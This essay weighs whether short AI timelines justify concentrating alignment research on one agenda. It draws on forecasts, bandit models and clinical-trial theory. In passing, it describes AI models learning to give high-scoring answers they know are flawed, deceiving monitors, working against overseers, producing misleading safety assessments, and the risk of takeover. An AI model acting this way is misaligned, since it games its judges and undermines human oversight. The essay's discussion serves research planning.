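# Do short AI timelines justify concentrating on the most promising alignment agendas?

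## The argument for concentrating effort

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. The central difficulty is that developers train these systems by rewarding outputs that human or automated judges rate highly, and judges make mistakes. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares a model in training to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and may learn to write answers that earn high marks even though the student knows they are flawed. Developers catch some of this behaviour in current models, but they cannot show in advance that any method will work on systems well beyond human ability.

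An *alignment agenda* is a line of research with an account of how it would help make advanced AI act as intended. Researchers are pursuing many such agendas. If AI powerful enough to change civilisation is only a few years off, a funder or laboratory may think there is no time to try them all and that most money and people should go to whichever looks best today. Whether that follows depends on when such AI arrives, what researchers can learn before then, and how well anyone can judge the agendas.

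### Five agendas

Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety gives most agendas a "theory of change", the steps by which the work would reduce the danger. The 2025 review covers dozens of agendas, and five of them show the range.

Scalable oversight is the design of supervision that keeps working when the AI system is more intelligent than its supervisors. In one version, debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, to catch deception early. It works only while that text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Model specifications and constitutions are written descriptions of values and rules that developers train a model to follow and then measure its behaviour against. Mechanistic interpretability is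 the study of a network's internal computations, either to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism or, in the "pragmatic" variety, to build simple tools for particular safety problems. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and concepts are, with the eventual aim of designing systems that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves.

These agendas are designed for different degrees of trouble. Arb Research classifies chain-of-thought monitoring and written specifications as work for the average case, and debate, reverse engineering and agent foundations as work for the worst case, in which a system might, for example, work against its overseers. Someone who expects mild trouble and someone who expects the worst could therefore rank the five agendas in opposite orders even if they agreed about every experiment.

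Companies also combine alignment agendas. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all consist mainly of some character training (shaping a model's general dispositions), some scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. The approach the largest developers favor is therefore already a combination, and whether it counts as one agenda or three matters to the argument for concentrating effort.

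### Timelines and deadlines

*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests some possible thresholds, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. *AI timelines* are probability distributions over the date when such AI arrives. Here, timelines are short when they put its arrival within about five years.

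Forecasters who worry about short timelines rarely rule out long ones. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, and his median date is 2038. He also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading voice for short timelines. Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he puts the chance that it arrives after 2050 at more than 10%. Irving expects full superintelligence in two or three years but thinks it could take ten or twenty.

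The arrival date matters to an agenda because it sets a *deadline*, after which further work on that agenda can no longer affect the outcome. The deadline may well come before the arrival, since a company needs time to build a new technique into its training. An agenda also has a *testing time*, which is how long people must work on it before they can judge its promise. For example, Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), thinks that if the centre's main technical bet is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). A test of that length would finish before most of the deadlines that people now discuss, but a four-year test might not.

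### Exploring and exploiting

To *explore* is to try options to learn how good they are, and to *exploit* is to use the option that looks best now. Anyone eating out in an unfamiliar city has to do some of both.

Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, deciphered some notes that the physicist Richard Feynman made in the late 1970s, when a friend at a Thai restaurant was hesitating between his usual ginger chicken and something new. In their version of the puzzle, a visitor has *n* nights left in a city. Each restaurant has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and one meal reveals it. Call the best quality found so far *b*. A new restaurant has an average quality of 1/2, so trying one costs the visitor *b* − 1/2 tonight, on average. In return the visitor may discover somewhere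 better. The expected improvement is (1 − *b*)²/2, and the visitor can enjoy it on each of the *n* − 1 nights that follow. Exploring is worthwhile as long as

(*n* − 1)(1 − *b*)²/2 > *b* − 1/2,

which is the same as saying that *b* is below √*n*/(√*n* + 1). That is Feynman's threshold, and Christian and colleagues prove that following it is optimal. With sixteen nights left the threshold is 0.8; with four it is 0.67; on the last night it is 0.5. A visitor who has found a restaurant of quality 0.7 should keep looking with six nights to go and should settle for it with five. Nothing about the restaurant has changed in between. There are just fewer dinners left on which a discovery could pay. (The 2,520 people who played this game in an experiment also lowered their standards as the nights ran out, though they did more exploring in the first few nights than a simple linear rule predicts.)

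One meal reveals a restaurant's quality exactly, while years of work on an alignment agenda may leave its promise in doubt. Theorists study this noisier situation as a *bandit problem*, a model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the player learns only by trying them. The visitor also enjoys every meal, whereas alignment work counts mostly through what developers have at the deadline. Both differences affect how far the lesson carries over, but information is still worth more to someone who has longer to use it.

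### The four premises

Applied to alignment, the argument for concentration runs as follows.

1. The deadline is near.
2. Exploring other agendas pays only through later use of what it teaches, and a near deadline leaves little time for that use.
3. Researchers can identify the *favourite* now, that is, the agenda with the highest estimated chance of success.
4. More effort on the favourite still buys substantial progress.

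So most effort should go to the favourite.

Suppose a funder supports a hundred researchers, expects the deadline in three years and considers scalable oversight the most promising agenda. If the funder moves thirty researchers from oversight to agent foundations, oversight loses their work immediately. If it takes two and a half years to learn whether agent foundations is any good, the funder has six months to act on the result, which may be negative. With a deadline twenty years away, the same test would leave more than seventeen years to use the result, and the move looks far more sensible. This part of the argument rests on premises 1 and 2.

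They do not show that the funder should choose scalable oversight. A near deadline is a reason to stop searching soon, but it doesn't indicate which agenda to choose, so the argument needs premise 3. It also needs premise 4, because the favoured agenda may already have all the people it can use. If seventy researchers can do all the useful work on oversight in three years, very little is lost if the other thirty work on something else.

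Few people defend all four premises together. Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) describes part of the argument, that short timelines seem to leave no time for some alignment research to matter, but does so to oppose it. A commenter under his post came closer to endorsing the argument, writing that time spent on deep theory is taken from policy or from safety work on existing and imminent systems, and that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. This reasoning favors work that produces results quickly, but several agendas do that. Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) assumes no major breakthroughs and relies on better versions of current tools, but it layers several of them. None of these writers picks a single agenda for the whole field.

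### What "concentrate" can mean

The word covers at least three different policies, and people who argue about focus can easily talk past each other.

A field concentrates when its members collectively pursue fewer agendas. The four premises are meant to support this policy, the only one of the three in dispute here. The dispute predates the current alarm about short timelines. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that alignment researchers had put all their eggs "in a few approach baskets" and calls for more schools of thought, but concedes that the field may lack the resources or time to back so many.

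A person or team concentrates by working on one agenda at a time, and specialists usually get further than people who divide their time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained why his group at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to interpretability work that it can check on today's models and connect to concrete safety goals. The field need not narrow when a team does this, since fifty teams with one agenda each can cover fifty agendas.

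Effort can also be concentrated in time, by spending more money and hiring more people sooner. For example, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs, and argues that the time for ambitious funding is now. Resolution thinks superintelligence may come in the next few years, yet it has chosen a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". Its founders accept something close to premise 1 and still spread their effort, so urgency alone does not commit anyone to a single agenda.

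### Where critics object

Critics of premise 3 doubt that anyone can yet tell which agenda will work. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and it has put about £5.6 million into a fund of more than £27 million for a broad portfolio of alignment projects. Irving told Reed that all the companies' evidence comes from models still below human level in important respects, and that he expects a marked change when models overtake their supervisors. If he is right, the agenda with the best record so far may owe that record to conditions that are about to end.

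Some critics of premise 2 appeal to *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A small team can keep an agenda alive so that the field can expand it if the favourite disappoints or the deadline turns out to be later than expected. Ord similarly argues that acting as if the most likely period were certain to be the right one leaves no hedge against the others.

Other critics of premise 2 ask who will do the later work. Nesov argues that AI systems could take up research that people leave unfinished, in which case a few months of their work before the deadline might be worth many years of human effort. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe handing a growing share of alignment research to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, but warn that the agents could produce compelling and catastrophically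 misleading safety assessments without intending to sabotage the work.

Premise 4 is false if the favourite cannot succeed however many people work on it. Christiano thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Further work on those methods would then give researchers more time to develop another approach, and having already started on one would help a good deal. He thinks the most promising backup is ARC's attempt to explain mechanistically why neural networks behave as they do, though he gives it only about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He still thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods, so he objects more to putting all effort into the favourite than to putting most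 of it there. Irving doubts premise 4 even if the companies' methods are sound, because so many safety researchers already work at AI companies that the next one adds less there than in a government or a non-profit.

### The decisions in order

A funder, a laboratory head or a researcher choosing a job faces these disagreements as a series of decisions. They first need a planning date, because the value of any result depends on how long there is to use it. They can then ask what exploration is worth before that date, and whether the evidence singles out a favourite agenda. The answers bear on how many agendas the field should pursue at once, and on what to do with those that people cannot finish in time. The next decision is where to place one more researcher or grant. The best choice can differ from the ideal division of effort across the whole field, because other people have already placed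 theirs. As new evidence comes in, somebody also has to decide when to narrow the range of agendas and when to give up a favourite for a rival.

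## Choosing the planning date

A single forecast year tells a funder little of what the forecaster believes. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) uses Kokotajlo's forecast as an example. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI as good as the top human experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

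Ord converts these figures into US presidential terms. Kokotajlo's distribution put 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. A funder who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. If the AI came early, a programme timed for 2031 would be half finished. If it came in 2045, the funder would have turned down slow projects that had time to finish. A funder who uses the whole distribution can estimate how well each plan would do in each period and weight the results by probability. A plan that is only second best for 2031 may well have the best weighted result.

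A forecast of a single year can also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.) A laboratory that had timed its research to that median would have gone from nearly four years left to little more than two.

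### How far apart the forecasts are

Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He thinks most people should have a distribution about this broad. Well-informed people disagree a great deal, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that the others are mistaken. Most forecasters known for short or long timelines also have broad distributions.

Some readers objected that Ord's thresholds for transformative AI could be years apart. He agreed that they are vague, but he wants to know the deadline for solving alignment or pausing AI development. If forecasters used a more precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, they would also have to forecast how its date relates to that deadline.

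Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a panel's forecasts from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, said 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives the median expert roughly a 20% chance by 2039, the same probability Ord puts on the next five years.

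Part of that gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI. It must be commercially available, outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AI could do most AI research, or take over, before meeting that standard. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give a starker example from a survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that people who use the same definition and data still often disagree.

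The panel may also underestimate near-term progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This is a reason to trust the panel less on the next few years, though it doesn't refute a median of 2050.

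### The evidence from late 2026

In the autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all conclude that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, one of the group, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, so his figures in Ord's essay are out of date.

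Others changed their forecasts too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Then, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until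 February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

Nobody has a formula that turns loss into an arrival year, so it is hard to say how far this should move a planning date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, so capabilities can improve a great deal while loss barely moves. He still takes the record as further evidence that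 progress is accelerating. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small set of test data.

The acceleration may also be real but temporary. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and made two years of ordinary human progress at once. A November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a similar explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. On a general index of capabilities, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps each company got a one-time boost from the same technique.

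If that is right, the pace may level off, but it may keep rising if AI is speeding up AI research. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is the case, so a planner has reason to shift some probability towards the next two or three years while keeping some on later years. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and deciding beforehand which observations would require a revision. One of their examples is AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

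### What a long project loses

Once a planner has a distribution, the cost of a delay is easy to estimate. Suppose a project would be worth *V* if it finished before the deadline and nothing otherwise. Let *L* be its lag, the time until people can use the result, and let *T* be the time until the deadline. Its expected value is

*V* × P(*T* > *L*).

Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact. He gives a 20% chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. Kokotajlo's median in March was 2030, and the five years would run into 2031, so on his figures the book keeps less than half. A five-year project therefore has to be 1.25 times as good as one that has its effect immediately on Ord's numbers, and more than twice as good on Kokotajlo's.

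Neither hurdle is prohibitive. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, and he guesses that an option taking five to ten years would still be the best about half the time after this correction. An alignment agenda faces a somewhat higher hurdle than a book with the same lag, since its deadline may fall before the AI arrives. But the formula may be too harsh, because it treats unfinished work as worthless.

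The November forecasts change the sum considerably. A five-year project that starts now would finish about four years after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. Their forecast assumes no major deliberate slowdown, however, and a planner has to allow for one. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a slowdown, that the project would have an 80% chance of finishing in time if it happened, and that it would have a 20% chance otherwise. The project then keeps

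0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

of its value. More than half of that remainder comes from the slowdown, so a planner who simply adopted the 2027 date would miss most of the case for the project.

### Weighting by leverage

A date deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by its *leverage*, which is how much good a given effort does if that date turns out to be correct. An unlikely date can still deserve a lot of attention if its leverage is high.

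Many people think short timelines have higher leverage because fewer people are working on AI risk now than will be later, and because a takeover is more likely if AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to remove. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) accepts both points but counters that longer timelines give people time to gather resources and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, for example, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, it would grow to between two and six times its present size. By then, though, governments and other funders would probably be spending more as well, and the best opportunities might be gone.

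The researchers' main addition is to multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without takeover, because preventing a takeover achieves more if that future is good. They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each world, they estimate the chance of clearing each of four further hurdles to a near-best future, assuming success at all earlier ones.

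| Chance, if AI does not take over, of | Researcher A, 2027 | Researcher A, 2035 | Researcher B, 2027 | Researcher B, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| avoiding failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
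| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

One researcher's numbers make the future worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world, and the other's make it worth 1.54 times as much. Forethought rounds this to 30 to 50% more. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. If 2035 were twice as likely, the cut for 2027 would have to be 2.6 to 3 points. Both researchers rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by then.

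These estimates are fragile because most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and moral reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. One researcher calls the numbers there "illegible guesses", and the other is particularly unsure about reflection. They say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have put short timelines ahead. The multiplication is more useful than its result because it accounts for how much removing the risk is worth, as well as how much risk the work removes.

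The same calculation favours an earlier planning date for researchers than for funders. If AI research is automated by 2027, people will probably be in short supply. Someone who knows the field and can start today would be unusually valuable, and Forethought finds it plausible that such a person could achieve the extra 30 to 50% of risk reduction. Money is less useful at short notice, because organisations cannot sensibly spend tens of billions of dollars before they have found projects and trained staff. If automation comes later, funders have time to build up their spending. The transition to superintelligence is also likely to be slower, which might let them pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers while these are still under human control. Forethought therefore thinks work against takeover has the highest leverage if automation comes in two to ten years, with direct workers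 planning for the early end of that range and funders for nearer 2035.

A funder still has reason to consider the next two years, since a grant that lets a capable researcher start tomorrow pays for short-timeline work. Money that can't buy such work is better spent later.

### Should most people plan for early arrival?

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against advanced AI arriving early. He is less sure that people who already work on AI risk should do so. He thinks they hedge strongly and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on short timelines, though he admits that it is hard to see their whole portfolio. Some of the best things people can do take years to grow. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members, and a research field can compound in a similar way. By 2035, other companies may also lead and the core technology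 may be different, so work closely tailored to today's systems could lose its value.

In the leading reply on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay, including its call for a broad distribution, but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He believes these have more leverage, partly because the problem is neglected now, but also because they are riskier and researchers can aim their work more accurately at a world that has changed less. He also expects people to think more practically about something close at hand. His probabilities are higher than Ord's, at perhaps 25% for the full automation of AI research in under two and a half years and 50% in under five. He expects work for short timelines to remain useful if AI comes later, but thinks work for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes sooner.

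A simple model shows how much of the dispute could come from the probabilities alone. Suppose that each doubling of the effort aimed at a date does the same amount of good, and that effort aimed at one date is useless for another. The best division of effort is then proportional to probability times leverage. Let early arrival mean within five years, and give it twice the leverage of later arrival. With Ord's 20%, the weights are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for early and 0.8 for late, so a third of the effort should go to short timelines. With Greenblatt's 50%, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the share is two thirds. On Ord's probability, early arrival would need more than four times the leverage before it deserved most of the effort. (Greenblatt's milestone is also somewhat narrower than Ord's, so they aren't forecasting quite the same thing.)

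Greenblatt's claim about transfer would raise the share further, because short-timeline work would then be useful for both dates. The claim is plausible if AI keeps developing along its present lines, since better monitoring of language models, for instance, should help with their successors. It is much less plausible if a different kind of system replaces them, which is the possibility Ord has in mind for 2035. Another reader doubted that short-timeline work is harmless if AI comes late, because AI companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify advancing the frontier themselves.

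Greenblatt's argument is stronger for researchers who can start now. Evidence since March has moved several forecasters towards his probabilities or beyond them, and Forethought's analysis supports early planning dates for these researchers for other reasons. But Greenblatt's claim is only about "most people", so it is compatible with the portfolio Ord discusses. If two thirds of the field's effort assumed early arrival, a third would still be left for projects that need ten years.

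### When the date makes no difference

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that, at any given time, it would take about 18 months to implement the best current alignment idea, do some basic tests and deploy it. In his view, if AI might arrive within that time, people should start implementing that idea. Otherwise they should look for better ideas, and it hardly matters whether they have ten years or a hundred.

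A reader replied that many alignment ideas are worth developing only on certain timelines, so "look for better ideas" is not much of a plan. The lag formula supports this view. The table gives the probability that a project finishes in time, assuming the chance of arrival is the same every year, so that the median determines the whole distribution.

| Median time to arrival | 18-month project | 5-year project | 10-year project |
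|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 59% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 years | 81% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 90% | 71% | 50% |
| 100 years | 99% | 97% | 93% |

Wentworth is right that moving the median AI timeline from ten years to a hundred changes little for an 18-month project, but the same change nearly doubles the value of a ten-year project. He conceded something like this when another reader asked what would follow if deployment took five years, saying he would then care about the chance of arrival within roughly five years. The threshold thus depends on how long the work takes, which is much longer for a programme of basic theory than for a new monitoring tool.

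In 2022, Wentworth could also say that most forecasters were very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 no longer have that confidence. Anyone who accepts their view is inside his window and, under his rule, should stop looking for new ideas and implement the best one available, which is close to concentration. The expert panel's dates fall well outside the window. A developer can also shorten the window, and so leave more time to search for ideas, by keeping safety methods ready for quick use, as Google DeepMind intends with its "anytime" approach.

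## Working out what exploration is worth before a deadline

Under Wentworth's rule, whether to keep looking for better ideas depends on how the time left compares with the time the work takes. A bandit problem puts numbers on that comparison. In this problem, a gambler must decide which of several slot machines gets the next coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose one of several treatments for the next patient. It also describes a version in which the machines are competing projects and each coin is a unit of work, which is close to a research funder's position.

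### A favourite and an untested alternative

Suppose a field has *n* years left before the deadline. Its favourite agenda yields 5 units of safety a year. (Nobody can measure safety this way, but only the proportions matter.) An alternative agenda has a 0.3 chance of yielding 10 units a year and otherwise yields 1. It takes *k* years of work to find out which, and the whole field works on one agenda at a time.

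While the test runs, the field can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 units a year, which is 1.3 fewer than the favourite would have given. When the test ends, the field keeps whichever agenda is better. It can then expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 units a year, or 1.5 more than before. Over the whole period, testing beats exploiting the favourite by

1.5(*n* − *k*) − 1.3*k* = 1.5*n* − 2.8*k*.

Testing therefore produces a net gain only if *n* exceeds about 1.87*k*. The table gives the gain or loss in units. If the deadline comes before the test ends, the field loses 1.3 units a year until the deadline.

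| Years left | 6-month test | 1-year test | 2-year test | 4-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.6 | +0.2 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 3 | +3.1 | +1.7 | −1.1 | −3.9 |
| 5 | +6.1 | +4.7 | +1.9 | −3.7 |
| 10 | +13.6 | +12.2 | +9.4 | +3.8 |

If the deadline is three years away, a two-year test leaves too little time to use its results, but a six-month test leaves plenty. So premise 2, that a near deadline leaves little time to use the results of exploration, may be true of one agenda and false of another in the same year. Someone who argues from short timelines alone has left out how long each agenda takes to test.

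The figure of 1.87 also depends heavily on the alternative's chance of being good. If that chance is 0.4, *n* need only exceed 1.2*k*. At 0.2 it must exceed 3.2*k*, and at 0.1 it must exceed 7.2*k*, so a one-year test would need more than seven years. A larger benefit can make up for a low chance of success. With a 0.1 chance of 20 units a year instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2.4*k*. Two people who agree about the deadline can therefore disagree about exploration because one is more optimistic about the alternative.

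The assumption that everyone joins the test also matters. Suppose a tenth of the field runs it while the rest stay with the favourite, and everyone switches if the result is good. If the small team is as quick as the whole field, the field loses 0.13 units a year during the test instead of 1.3, and the test is worthwhile as long as *n* exceeds 1.09*k*. Adding people doesn't speed up some tests much, for instance because they depend on one long experiment or a few people's ideas. But if a test needs a fixed amount of labour, a tenth of the people will take ten times as long and may not finish before the deadline.

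### When nobody knows the deadline

Now suppose the test takes two years and the deadline is equally likely to come in two years or in ten. The field loses 2.6 units if the deadline comes in two years, because the result arrives too late to use, and gains 9.4 if it comes in ten. The average gain is 3.4 units, so the field should run the test despite the even chance of wasting it.

Greater leverage in the two-year case can reverse this result. If a given effort does four times as much good in that case, the weights on the two cases become 0.8 and 0.2, and testing loses 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.2 × 9.4 = 0.2 units. If it does twice as much good, testing still gains 1.4 units. Testing breaks even at a ratio of about 3.6, so a planner needs a fairly strong view about leverage to reject the test on these grounds.

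Planning for the average date can be a mistake. The same two possible deadlines average six years, and a four-year test would lose 2.2 units if the deadline were certain to be six years away. But with the two possible deadlines, the test loses 2.6 units if the deadline comes in two years and gains 3.8 if it comes in ten, for an average gain of 0.6. An early deadline limits the loss because the field stops losing when time runs out, while the gain keeps growing the later the deadline comes.

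Statisticians have studied the same problem in medicine. In Anscombe's 1963 model, a fixed number of patients need one of two treatments. Some take part in a trial, and the others then receive whichever treatment did better. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) lets the number of patients be unknown, because a superior new drug might arrive and end the comparison. It shows that a planner should then use the expected number of patients left after the trial, counting zero for cases where the new drug has already arrived.

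The equivalent for a research field is the expected number of years left after the test, counting zero if the deadline has passed. If the deadline has the same chance of arriving every year, the test in the example is worth running whenever its chance of finishing in time is above 46%. A two-year test therefore needs a median deadline of at least 1.8 years, whereas a known deadline would have to be at least 3.7 years away. The thresholds differ because, under a constant yearly chance, a field that gets through the two years of the test can expect as much time ahead of it as it had at the start. Jobjörnsson and Christensen also use a distribution with a longer tail, under which the expected time remaining goes up as the years pass. Ord's timelines are broadly like this. Someone confident that the deadline falls in 2027 or 2028 has a very different distribution and should use the stricter threshold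 for a known deadline.

Jobjörnsson and Christensen assume that the arrival of the new drug is unrelated to which of the two treatments is better. In alignment, the date of transformative AI may well be related to which agenda is better, since work tailored to today's systems should do relatively well if transformative AI arrives soon. The favourite might then yield 7 units in the short case and 4 in the long one. Testing would lose more in the short case and gain more in the long one, so the two cases would favour opposite choices even more strongly.

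### How much testing a short horizon allows

The example fixes the length of the test, but researchers can often choose it. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, ask how many patients should take part in a trial if *N* patients will need treatment in total. For large *N*, the best trial size grows with the square root of *N*.

A rough argument shows why. Suppose the trial has *m* patients, who lose an average of *a* each because some receive the worse treatment. After the trial, the estimated difference between the treatments is off by roughly 1/√*m*. The doctors will choose wrongly only if the true difference is about that small, which has a probability of roughly 1/√*m*, and each later patient then loses roughly 1/√*m*. The expected loss per later patient is the product of the two, or *b*/*m* for some constant *b*. With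 *N* later patients, the total expected loss is about *am* + *bN*/*m*, which is lowest when *m* = √(*bN*/*a*).

In one example from Stallard and colleagues, the old treatment works half the time and the new one's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With 100 patients, the best trial has 9 of them. The approximate formula, which is √*N* in this example, gives 10. With 10,000 patients, the trial should have about 100, which is only 1% of the patients instead of 9%. By the same rule, a field whose deadline moved from twenty years away to five should do half as much testing, which would take up twice the share of its remaining time. Stallard and colleagues find that the rule also holds if a new treatment could end the process at any moment, with the expected number of patients in place of *N*.

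A short horizon also lowers the standard of proof. Suppose doctors know nothing about the two treatments beforehand and can stop the trial at any point. Jobjörnsson and Christensen estimate that, early in such a trial, doctors should stop approximately when the p-value falls below the fraction of all patients who have taken part so far. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if the treatments were equally good.) After 10 patients out of 1,000 they should wait for a p-value of 1%, but after 10 out of 200 they can act on 5%. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports Manski and Tetenov's related conclusion that a trial large enough for a nearly optimal choice can be much smaller than one that meets the usual standards of statistical power. A funder who asks how long it would take to settle an agenda's worth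 beyond dispute will therefore overestimate *k* and turn down some tests that would be worth running.

But the best amount of testing can also be zero. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* describes a case where prior evidence already favours the new treatment. If fewer than about 3,000 patients need it, it is best to approve it without any trial, and above that number the square-root pattern returns. The argument for concentrating on the most promising alignment agendas is similar, because it holds that people should act on what they already believe when the favourite is strong enough and the horizon is short enough.

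The square-root rule also assumes that scaling down a test reduces what it teaches only gradually. Doctors can learn something about a drug from nine patients, but a funder might learn nothing from nine weeks of agent foundations research. The rule fits much better when inexpensive tests give frequent results, as with new monitoring tools that a developer can try on existing models.

### What people do when their choices run out

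*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that the best balance between exploring and exploiting is usually impossible to calculate outside simple examples. Psychologists have studied how people choose between the two, often using the Horizon Task from *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014).

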